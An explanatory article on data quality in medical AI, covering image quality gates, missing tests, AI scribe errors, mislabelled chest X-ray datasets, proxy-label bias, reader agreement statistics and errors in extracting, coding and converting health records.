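A quality gate is software that grades each image and rejects those below a threshold. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people and gets good images of 800, borderline images of 100 and poor images of 100. A tenth of each group has eye disease. The diagnostic model's sensitivity is 95% on good images, 80% on borderline ones and 40% on poor ones, and its specificity is 95%, 80% and 60% respectively. The clinic refers everyone the model flags and everyone whose image the gate rejects. All the flagged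 patients attend, and the specialists miss no cases.

| Images rejected | Sensitivity on the rest | Patients referred | Cases found if all rejected patients attend | Cases found if half attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 178 | 88 | 88 |
| Poor | 93% | 238 | 94 | 89 |
| Poor and borderline | 95% | 312 | 96 | 86 |

Making the quality check stricter raises the sensitivity that the developer can report, but it also sends more people to the specialist, most of them healthy. If only half of the patients whose data fail the check go to the specialist, the strictest check finds fewer cases than no check at all, despite having the highest reported sensitivity.

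In this example, rejecting a group of images finds more cases only if the share of rejected patients who attend follow-up is higher than the model's sensitivity on those images. Poor images are worth rejecting once attendance passes 40%, and borderline images only once it passes 80%. A clinic with a specialist on site can therefore set a strict quality threshold. A village clinic whose patients lose a day's wages to travel may do better with a looser threshold, or with remote review like that adopted by the Thai researchers.

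Few programmes publish the numbers needed for this calculation. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 31 studies left out ungradable images when reporting AI performance. It also notes that the lack of data on these images hides how many patients drop out of screening. Studies that leave out these images report only the second column of the table.

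An immediate retake avoids the trade-off for some patients, because it takes a minute and doesn't require another journey. The Tamil Nadu clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, gave drops to widen the pupil and tried again. A retake can fix blur or bad light, and drops can fix a narrow pupil, but neither clears a cataract. Referral is still useful for patients with a dense cataract, since the cataract may need treatment.

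In Tamil Nadu the system rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. People over 60 made up 34% of the sample but only 29% of the accepted images. A new dataset built only from accepted images would therefore under-represent older patients.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A missing entry in a medical record can be as informative as a recorded one. Doctors order tests when something worries them, so the absence of a test often means that the patient seemed well. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, call this informative presence. In their example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, while another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a reason to check.

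How often staff test a patient is informative too. An intensive care patient with high and unstable blood sugar will have many more glucose readings than a stable one. Sisk and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than the result did. Timing can also mislead. Caroline Chung told the National Academies symposium that patients scanned every two months will show disease progression earlier than patients scanned every six months.

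Developers can use the gap directly. Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which staff always measure, and bilirubin, a blood test of liver function that they order only for some patients. The simplest method adds an indicator for the missing test:

g(Pr(Y = 1)) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR.

Here Y = 1 means that the patient dies, X is the bilirubin result, Z is blood pressure, and R is 1 if the bilirubin test was not done and 0 if it was. The function g converts a probability to a scale on which the terms can be added. The developers fill in X with an estimate when the test is missing, and γ captures what can be inferred about the patient from the test being missing. If doctors skip the test in patients who look well, γ will be negative and the model will lower its estimate of those patients' risk. Sisk and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed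 (24 of 36 articles) used an indicator of this kind or a summary such as the number of tests.

The weakness is that γ reflects a hospital's testing habits as well as its patients' health. If another hospital skips bilirubin tests at weekends because its laboratory is short of staff, the model will still count the missing tests as a sign of good health. Sisk and colleagues warn that such models may not transfer to places with different measurement protocols, though they are less concerned about models used where they were built. Even there, a new testing policy could change what a missing result means.

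A completeness check would be more useful if the record distinguished a test that nobody ordered from one that staff ordered but never carried out and one whose result was lost. Making the field compulsory is a poor solution because it encourages staff to enter something just to move on. Some clinicians in the Australian injury records appear to have done this by always entering the same side of the body.

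### Diagnosis codes and copied text

Besides influencing the choice between similar diagnosis codes, billing can add false codes to a record and leave out true ones. A doctor who orders a scan to rule out a blood clot may have to enter a clot as the reason, and that code can stay in the record after the scan comes back clear. A condition may also go uncoded because nobody billed for treating it. Checks at data entry usually test whether a code exists in the coding system, so both records pass. Comparing the codes with the treatment record catches some of these errors.

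Copied notes are harder to check because the text was often correct when someone first wrote it. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022), cited in the National Academies account, found extensive copying and pasting in electronic records. Suppose a note on Monday lists a blood thinner, a doctor stops the drug on Wednesday, and a colleague pastes Monday's list into Friday's note. The old list now has Friday's date, so a check for outdated entries will treat it as current.

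Software can highlight passages that match earlier notes, which helps the person signing the note and anyone who later uses it as data. However, a match doesn't show whether the condition is unchanged or nobody checked it again. Banning copying altogether would make doctors retype long histories and introduce new mistakes.

### Notes drafted by AI

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and approve. These tools save typing but can leave things out or add things that nobody said. These errors enter the patient's record, and possibly the training data of later models, unless the doctor notices them.

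*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts.

| Problem in the draft | Share of assessed drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
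| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and a third listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. About two thirds of the drafts had no reported problem.

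The participants were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, mostly within hours, and assessed fewer notes than the team had asked for. They had no recording to compare with the note, so they may have forgotten the same details the software omitted. The true rate of omissions could therefore be higher than 18%. But the pilot is more than two years old, and newer software may do better.

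Other published rates look much lower because they are calculated per sentence rather than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47% contained invented content. The evaluators judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect care. If inventions occurred independently in each sentence, an eight-sentence note would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one, close to the figure from Davis. *Beyond human ears* adds that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as inventions while others include omissions and inconsistencies, so a hospital can't compare two products by their published rates.

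Outside Davis, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) also found omissions in all six primary care products it compared. Adding a camera may help. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a scribe that used video as well as audio made errors in 46 of 2,160 items in simulated medication histories, and only 10 of the 46 were omissions. One of the other 36 errors was dangerous because it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no allergies.

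An AI scribe can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two products in simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One product carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the note far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). This seriously weakens physician review as a safeguard, because a physician who needs an interpreter heard the same wrong version and has no reason to correct the draft.

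Hospitals can monitor how much physicians change the drafts, which takes less effort than asking them to fill in assessments. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. Of the 960 notes with editing data, they left 14.9% unchanged. An unchanged note may have been correct, or the physician may have signed it without reading it closely. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of unchanged notes with recordings of the visits.

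## Errors in the labels that models learn from

A model can learn the wrong answer from an otherwise accurate record if its label is wrong. The likely errors depend on where the label came from.

### Where labels come from

Labels based on a doctor's reading of an image can be wrong because doctors make mistakes. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists err in 3% to 5% of their daily work and that readers disagree in nearly 25% of cases on certain tasks. Sometimes the image alone can't establish the diagnosis. Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* that a biopsy is the gold standard for a lung nodule, but many patients never have one. Doctors then label the nodule from a computed tomography (CT) scan, so the label records only how it looked.

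Software can label hundreds of thousands of images by extracting labels from doctors' existing reports, but it can misread a report, and the report can omit findings. Diagnosis codes take even less work to use as labels, but they contain billing errors introduced when the data was collected.

Labels based on later outcomes, such as death or readmission within 30 days, can also be wrong or misleading, even though nobody has to interpret an image. A hospital may never learn that a patient was readmitted somewhere else. An outcome also depends on the care a patient received, so a patient saved by treatment gets the same label as one who was never in danger.

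Some developers have trained models on invented cases, whose labels nobody can check against what happened to a patient. Zhang and Zhang relay reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, often gave "unsafe and incorrect" advice, and that its developers had trained it on hypothetical patients, using treatments recommended by a few experts in each type of cancer. This second-hand account gives no error rate.

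### Chest X-ray labels taken from reports

Much research on chest X-rays relies on a few public datasets with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, labelled in this way for 14 findings. The CheXpert software also labelled MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110 images from a hospital in Boston. A different program labelled the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health.

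In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14 and counted a label as correct if the image could plausibly show the finding. The dataset's developers had tested their software on a separate collection of reports.

| Label | Correct according to the images | Correct in the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
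| Enlarged heart | 70% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 93% |
| Nodule | 76% | 96% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | Not tested |

The emphysema labels were so poor because the word has two meanings. Of the images with that label, 86% showed air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) rather than the lung disease.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists accepted 49% to 59% of the labels, but only 15% to 40% of the lung cancer labels. The error rate across the full datasets is probably lower, because the sample drew equally from six categories and so over-represented difficult conditions. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 images, and the original report supported the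 radiologists in 64 of them. Most of the errors therefore arose when software extracted the labels from the reports. For example, the software labelled a patient in MIMIC-CXR as having pneumonia when the report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

Better labeling software would not remove all the errors. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared a radiologist who read the summaries of 500 CheXpert reports with five radiologists who examined the images and voted. In 101 cases the panel saw an enlarged heart that the report reader had marked as absent. Radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed, and some mention it only in the body of the report, not the summary.

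The image panel could be wrong too. In one case the report described "decreased pulmonary edema", meaning less fluid in the lungs than before, while the panel saw no edema. The reporting doctor had the patient's history and earlier scans, but the panel had only one image. An X-ray dataset can therefore have two defensible labels for the same patient, and developers need to decide which one their model should predict.

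Large language models now read reports more accurately than the older software. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the cases in which the new and old labels differed, and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 general cases and 91 of 99 cases about enlarged lymph nodes. But GPT-5.4 was given only the text, so it could not find anything the reports left out.

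### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still be a poor choice. Health systems in the United States use commercial software to find patients who need extra support, such as a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing its risk scores with the later health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra support.

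At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software didn't use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The researchers discuss barriers such as transport, work and distrust of the health system as possible reasons. Whatever the cause, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same costs, and therefore the same score.

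Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models that differed only in their labels and compared the 3% of patients that each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

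The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Data checks could not have found this problem, because every cost in the claims could be correct. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it comes from recorded diagnoses and so may understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor. But blood pressure and blood sugar readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, which makes the main finding more convincing.

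### Agreement between readers

Developers often judge labels by how well two readers agree. Some agreement happens by luck, particularly when both readers mark most images as normal. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 X-rays:

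| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reader A: no pneumonia | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 images, so observed agreement is 0.88. If each had marked pneumonia at random at their own rate, both would have marked it in 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032 of the images, and neither would have marked it in 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.704, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59.

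For a rarer disease, the same 88% agreement can be barely better than chance. If two readers each mark seven of 100 images and have only one in common, they still agree on 88 images, but kappa falls to 0.08. A single category can also have a low kappa when the overall kappa is high. In CT-RATE, the old and new labels had a kappa of 0.884 overall but only 0.309 for enlarged lymph nodes, even though they agreed on that finding in 79.4% of reports. Some of the old labels were positive just because the report mentioned small lymph nodes. Jain and colleagues compared radiologists' labels of reports with radiologists' labels of the images and found an average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain findings were counted.

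Kappa measures agreement between readers, so it doesn't detect errors they share. Suppose CT scans later reveal pneumonia in five of the 76 patients whom both readers cleared. Kappa is still 0.59, because the readers agreed on all five. Readers can make the same mistake because they see the same flat image or had the same training.

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists per image judged labels that language models had proposed, and agreed with a kappa of 0.622. Some of that agreement may come from seeing the same proposed labels rather than from independent readings.

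### More readers and better evidence

Adding readers reduces careless mistakes. If three readers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. In adjudication, another expert settles the cases the readers disagree on, or the readers discuss them. In the table, an adjudicator would review the 12 disputed images. The five patients both readers missed would stay mislabelled, so it is worth sending the adjudicator a random sample of the undisputed images too.

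Majority voting also discards information, because a vote of three to two produces the same label as a unanimous one. Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists gave different verdicts on about 20% of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing or could not make out the finding. Developers can preserve this disagreement by recording the share of readers who saw the disease, or by using an "uncertain" label as CheXpert does. Rafferty and Rajan favour retaining uncertainty, though they note that researchers have not agreed on a method. Vote shares suit truly ambiguous images, but they work badly if one reader in three is a specialist who spots what the others miss, because a clear case of disease then gets a label of 0.33.

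Leaving out disputed images makes a test easier. The RSNA benchmark drew its 200 images from a pool in which at least two of the three radiologists fully agreed with the proposed labels. A model's score on these images may overstate how well it would do on images that doctors find difficult.

A stronger reference standard, such as a CT scan for an X-ray finding or a biopsy for a nodule, can correct mistakes that all the readers share. It is usually too expensive for a whole training set but may be affordable for a test set, which can be much smaller. Doctors tend to biopsy nodules that look suspicious, so a test set of biopsied nodules will contain few that look harmless. Developers can use follow-up scans to establish the diagnosis for patients who had no biopsy.

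### Models that flag suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so developers of medical AI also use models to find likely errors. Confident learning, a common version of this method, flags labels that strongly contradict a model's predictions on cases left out of its training.

Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, tested a related method on images from a pill-sized camera that patients swallow. Their software relabelled 31,650 of about 3.5 million images and removed another 167,709. Three gastroenterologists then examined 100 of the most suspicious images and found that 78 had the wrong label. All three were co-authors, and two had helped to create the dataset. The share of real errors among the other flagged images may be much lower, because the doctors checked only images that were among the most suspicious.

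Training on the filtered data still raised the F1 score from 53.7% to 71.6% on a test set that the team had not cleaned. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that are true cases.

When the team filtered the test set as well, precision rose from 73.0% to 89.9%. This second gain is much weaker evidence than the first because the filter removes images whose labels contradict a model's predictions. A similar model will therefore score better on the remaining images even if the removed labels were correct.

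Practitioners interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues recognised this circularity, and some insisted on keeping human checks. When many labels share an error, the method can even flag the correct ones as mistakes. In ChestX-ray14, most emphysema labels wrongly referred to air under the skin. A model trained on them could learn that meaning and then flag the few correct labels as errors.

Tests with artificial errors can make a method for finding wrong labels look better than it is. Werner and colleagues planted 2,360 wrong labels in a dataset, and their software corrected or removed 2,262 of them. They had chosen the images at random, mostly from the harder ones, whereas real errors often follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning without planted errors, although on 40,000 images of scanned documents rather than medical data. Human reviewers found wrong or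 doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages, and confident learning with default settings found less than a quarter of these. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* also reports that confident learning misses many mislabelled medical images. A short list of suspect labels is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

Automated detection of incorrect labels is useful for deciding which cases experts should review first. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Xu, Fan and Xu (2026) flagged 980 eye photographs, 9.1% of their dataset. After reviewing and correcting those labels, they retrained their model for diabetic eye disease and report that it improved.

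### Why errors in test labels can do more harm

Errors in training labels can weaken a model. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) found that a model trained to detect collapsed lungs reached an AUROC of 0.858 with labels extracted from radiology reports and 0.934 with manual labels. Developers need accurate test labels to measure such a loss reliably and to tell whether correcting the training labels has improved the model.

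Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect on 10,000 patients. Suppose 1,000 of them have a disease and a perfect model flags exactly those 1,000. The software that produces the test labels finds every true case but also labels 5% of the 9,000 healthy patients, or 450 people, as ill. The model correctly leaves these 450 unflagged, and the test counts each of them as a missed case. Measured sensitivity is 1,000/1,450, or 69%. If the software mislabels 10% of healthy patients, measured sensitivity falls to 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 53% to the 5% error rate, but its results section and the arithmetic support 10%.)

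The same random errors do much less harm in training. They raise the predicted risks, whereas cases that go unrecorded at random lower them, but with either kind of error the model still ranks patients correctly.

Errors that follow a pattern can make developers choose the wrong model. Suppose the 450 mislabelled patients all have old scars on their lungs. Model A flags only the 1,000 ill patients, while model B also flags everyone with scars. Measured against the labels, model B has perfect sensitivity and specificity, and model A has a sensitivity of 69%. The developers would choose model B, and 450 healthy people would go on to treatment or further tests.

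Flawed reference labels can also distort studies of how well people work with AI. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the apparent benefit of AI help for non-expert annotators depended strongly on whether the reference labels were valid. On images whose original labels were disputed by an independent panel of radiologists, the AI model did not particularly favour those labels, so the contested labels alone were enough to distort the scores.

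If experts have time to check only a few hundred cases, developers should usually have them start with the test set. The developers can then measure whether the cheaper training labels are good enough for the model's intended use.

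## Errors in storage, linkage and conversion

Hospitals organise their databases for treating and billing patients, so engineers have to extract and rearrange the data before developers can train a model. Software does most of this work, and one mistake in the code can alter thousands of correct records.

In an invented example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse draws her blood at 23:40 on 3 March, and the laboratory measures troponin I, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. At 00:50 on 4 March, the laboratory reports 44.1 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL), just under its upper limit of 45. Before researchers can use this number, engineers must extract it from the hospital's systems, match it to the right patient, translate its code and unit, assign it a time, disguise the patient's identity and load it into a research database.

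### Extraction and patient matching

The laboratory, the intensive care unit and the emergency department may each have their own database. An engineer writes queries to copy the required data from these databases into a few large tables. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe more than forty problems that arise during extraction and the preparation that follows. Their list comes from selected literature and their own projects, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

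A database query finds only the items the engineer knows to search for. If a ward's software recorded a device as a "central catheter" for one year and the engineer searches for "central venous catheter", that year's patients are missing from the results. Researchers who receive the finished tables are unlikely to notice, because nothing marks the gap.

Extraction can also lose extreme results. When the level of D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, exceeds what the instrument can measure, the laboratory may report "> 7650". Software that accepts only numbers may leave the field blank, which removes the most abnormal results. Conversely, a missing result can be mistaken for a real one when it is recorded as a number. In the records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, a laboratory value of 0 meant that no result was available.

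These errors often show up as an unexpected share of missing values. Hospitals know nearly every patient's age, so if 30% of ages are missing, the likely cause is a broken link between tables. A column with no missing values can be just as suspicious if it records a test that not every patient gets, because the extraction software may have filled in the gaps.

Record matching can split one patient into two or combine two patients into one. Suppose the woman with chest pain once registered under another surname and has two patient numbers. The hospital merges them, but the laboratory's system never receives the change. The research database then contains one woman with chest pain and no troponin result, and another with a troponin result and no symptoms. If the software instead joins two different people, the combined record attributes one person's diseases to the other. That error is harder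 to notice because the record looks more complete. Albu and colleagues suggest comparing dates of birth across the linked systems, which exposes most wrong links, but not those between twins.

Some patients in hospital records are not real, because hospitals create test patients to try out new software. Moving to a new record system can also leave "ghost" admissions behind. Engineers can remove test patients if they have a list of their patient numbers, but researchers who receive disguised numbers can't use such a list.

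Duplicates need more judgement. *Transforming Estonian health data* describes a project that linked insurance claims, health records and prescriptions for a tenth of Estonia's population. The same diagnosis could appear in all three sources, with no shared number to show that the entries referred to one event. The team kept every copy and recorded its source. This avoids deleting the record of a real second illness, but anyone who counts rows without checking the source may count one illness three times.

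### Codes and units

Each laboratory has its own names for tests. To combine results, staff translate these names into a shared system, usually LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). It has more than 104,000 codes, which distinguish tests by what they measure, in what sample and how.

Staff often choose different codes for the same test. Cholan, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding laboratory testing data*, compared the codes used at five US medical centres with those that the test manufacturers recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%), but one centre accounted for 108 of the mismatches. The rate at the other four was 21%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to a typical hospital.

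Few institutions seem to know how well they translate their own data into standard codes. Richesson, Campion and colleagues (2025), in *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*, surveyed 19 US research centres. Fifteen estimated the share of their laboratory tests that had a LOINC code, and the estimates ranged from 8% to 97%. Only three reported a formal procedure for assigning codes, and 11 were unsure whether they had one.

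Two results may not be comparable even when both have the right code. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) created the same simulated patient at hospitals in Nebraska and Dallas and sent results for nine tests between them. For each hospital's values, they used the average results that laboratories with its type of instrument had obtained from the same specimen.

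| Test | Nebraska | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin I | 14 pg/mL (normal below 21) | 44.1 pg/mL (normal up to 45) |
| D-dimer | 278.7 ng/mL (normal below 500) | 0.368 mcg/mL (normal up to 0.50) |
| Haemoglobin A1c | 5.92% (normal 4.0 to 6.0) | 5.74% (normal below 5.7) |

The invented patient's result of 44.1 pg/mL is normal in Dallas but more than twice the limit in Nebraska, where a doctor might suspect a heart attack. For haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, the higher of the two results is the normal one.

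The two hospitals used different LOINC codes for troponin and two of the other five tests that Luu and colleagues compared in detail. The Dallas hospital used the code for an older, less sensitive kind of troponin test. Correcting it would give both hospitals the same code, but the codes would then no longer show that their troponin results are on different scales. The name of the instrument would distinguish the results, but neither hospital's health record displayed it.

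Inconsistent units cause similar problems. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, about a kidney disease dataset, reports up to six units for creatinine, a standard kidney test. Where the unit was unknown, the researchers inferred it from the distribution of the values.

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, automated this kind of inference on 6.34 billion results from cancer patients. Their software stores a preferred unit and a reasonable range for each test, such as 40 to 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for blood glucose. If a record gives a glucose of 120 grams per decilitre, converting it to mg/dL gives 120,000, which is far outside the range. If the "milli" was left out by mistake, the value is 120 mg/dL, which is within the range, so the software corrects the unit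 and leaves the number alone.

The share of results with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. A unit counted as correct if it matched the developers' own table, which they also used to make the corrections. Some of the 26.9% of results that did not match at first had an equivalent unit rather than a wrong one. The developers, who work for the company that owns the data, did not compare the corrected results with the original laboratory reports.

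A glucose result of "45" with no unit shows how such inference can fail. In the acne study, the researchers took 45 to mean 4.5 millimoles per litre with the decimal point missing, which is 81 mg/dL and normal. But 45 mg/dL would be dangerously low, and 45 millimoles per litre, or 810 mg/dL, would be a medical emergency. Assuming a normal result is sensible for women with acne, but in an emergency department it could hide a life-threatening one. The cancer software would accept 45 as mg/dL because the value falls within its range.

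### Several times for one event

A laboratory result has at least five possible times: when the doctor ordered the test, when the nurse planned to take the sample, when she took it, when a preliminary result appeared and when the laboratory confirmed it. The invented patient's troponin reflects the state of her heart at 23:40, so a researcher who wants to know when the damage began should use that time. A model's inputs should use 00:50, when the result became available. Otherwise, the model could be trained to make a prediction at midnight using a result nobody had yet.

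Blood culture results often arrive more than a day after the blood is drawn. If the database stores only the time of the last change, a correction made a week later moves the result's recorded time by a week.

The recorded times of nurses' observations are even less reliable. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software records the planned time of 08:00. A large share of entries at exactly 08:00 or 23:00 is a useful warning that this is happening. Developers can then treat these entries as available only from the end of the shift.

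De-identification changes the times again. To protect privacy, engineers replace patient numbers and often shift dates, usually by the same amount for all of one patient's records. If they shift the invented patient's dates by 200 days, her blood sample falls on 19 September and the 70 minutes between sample and result are unchanged, but the season is wrong, which matters for a model of influenza. A shift of 364 days, exactly 52 weeks, would keep the weekday and change the calendar date by only a day or two.

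Shifting each patient's dates by a different amount separates people who were on the same ward on the same night, so researchers can no longer work out how full the ward was. If the software shifts the laboratory table but misses the admissions table, many results will be dated outside the patient's stay. A few such results are normal, because some results come back after discharge.

### Loading into a common data model

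A common data model is an agreed set of tables and codes into which different hospitals convert their data. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) model, which is widely used in research, has separate tables for people, measurements, drugs and so on, and gives each medical concept a standard number. Once two hospitals have converted their records, a researcher can run the same query on both without seeing either hospital's original database.

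Converting local codes to OMOP's standard concepts loses some information. A code without a standard equivalent gets the number 0. Other codes fit only a broader concept, as when software replaced the code for a specific biopsy with a vaguer one. OMOP also has columns for the original codes, so the loss is reversible if engineers fill them in.

How much is lost in conversion depends on the data and on what the team counts. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) covers records in openEHR, a standard for structuring health records. *ETL* describes converting example data in the format of German health insurance claims. *Transforming a Large-Scale Prostate Cancer Outcomes Dataset* covers patients from more than 140 care providers, and *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* combines 14 studies.

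| Conversion | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* | Main concept fields with no standard concept | 25 of 291 (8.6%) |
| *ETL* | Diagnosis records with a standard concept | 99.9% |
| *ETL* | Drug records with a standard concept | 0.1% |
| *Transforming a Large-Scale Prostate Cancer Outcomes Dataset* | Data fields that fitted an OMOP table | 78% |
| *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* | Records converted | More than 99.9% |

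The German drug records failed to convert because the project had no mapping from German pharmacy numbers to standard drug concepts. A model trained on such data would learn from records with many diagnoses and almost no medicines. In the prostate cancer conversion, the team excluded only 0.8% of cases but left more than a fifth of the fields unmapped, so reporting only the excluded cases would have made the conversion look almost lossless.

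None of these figures measures whether the chosen concepts were right, since a diagnosis translated into the wrong standard concept counts as a success in all of them. *Adoption of the OMOP CDM for Cancer Research using Real-world Data*, a review, found 12 studies that converted data without reporting any direct evaluation of translation quality.

### What automated rules can catch

After loading the data, most teams run automated checks. A common tool for OMOP databases is the Data Quality Dashboard from Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an open research collaboration. A typical check fails if, among the rows to which a condition applies, the share that break it is above a threshold.

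*INSPIRE datahub* describes data quality rules at three levels. Some check a whole table, for example whether each person has any recorded events. Others check one field, for example whether a drug column contains only drug concepts. The most specific check a single concept, and would flag a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a woman or an impossible value for a given test and unit.

The software runs many checks because it applies each kind of rule to many fields. *Harmonizing population health data into OMOP common data model* reports more than 3,300 checks on data from Nairobi. PCORnet, a US research network, turned 13 rules into 314 measures, according to *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)*.

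A conversion can have a high pass rate and still have a serious gap, because each check counts equally in the total, whether it concerns the only column of drug codes or a field nobody uses. The German conversion passed 1,262 of the 1,374 checks in its main set (92%), although almost no drug record had a standard concept.

Data can also pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose the software attaches the invented patient's troponin result to another woman on the same ward. The value is in a plausible range, with a valid code and unit. The other woman has a patient record, and the test took place after her birth and during her stay. No rule fails, because the misplaced result still fits the data model. Some research blurs the difference between fitting the model and being true. For example, *Toward bidirectional FHIR–OMOP CDM transformations using TermX* defines accuracy as conformance to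 the requirements of the target model.

Comparing the new database with its source catches more errors. The Nairobi team compared the number of people before and after conversion, and the prostate cancer team ran the same queries on both versions. These comparisons reveal lost rows but miss swaps between two patients, which leave every total unchanged. To find swaps, someone has to trace a random sample of results back to the hospital's records. If 1% of results belong to the wrong patient, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

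### Silent changes

A correct conversion can become wrong when, for example, a laboratory buys a new instrument, switches glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L, or starts using a new code. Some databases store only the current unit for each test, so after a switch they show old results with the new unit, even though they were recorded in the old one. Changes to diagnosis codes can also leave gaps in the data. Albu and colleagues describe a transition between two versions of the international disease codes during which hospitals did not have to code diagnoses for a calendar year.

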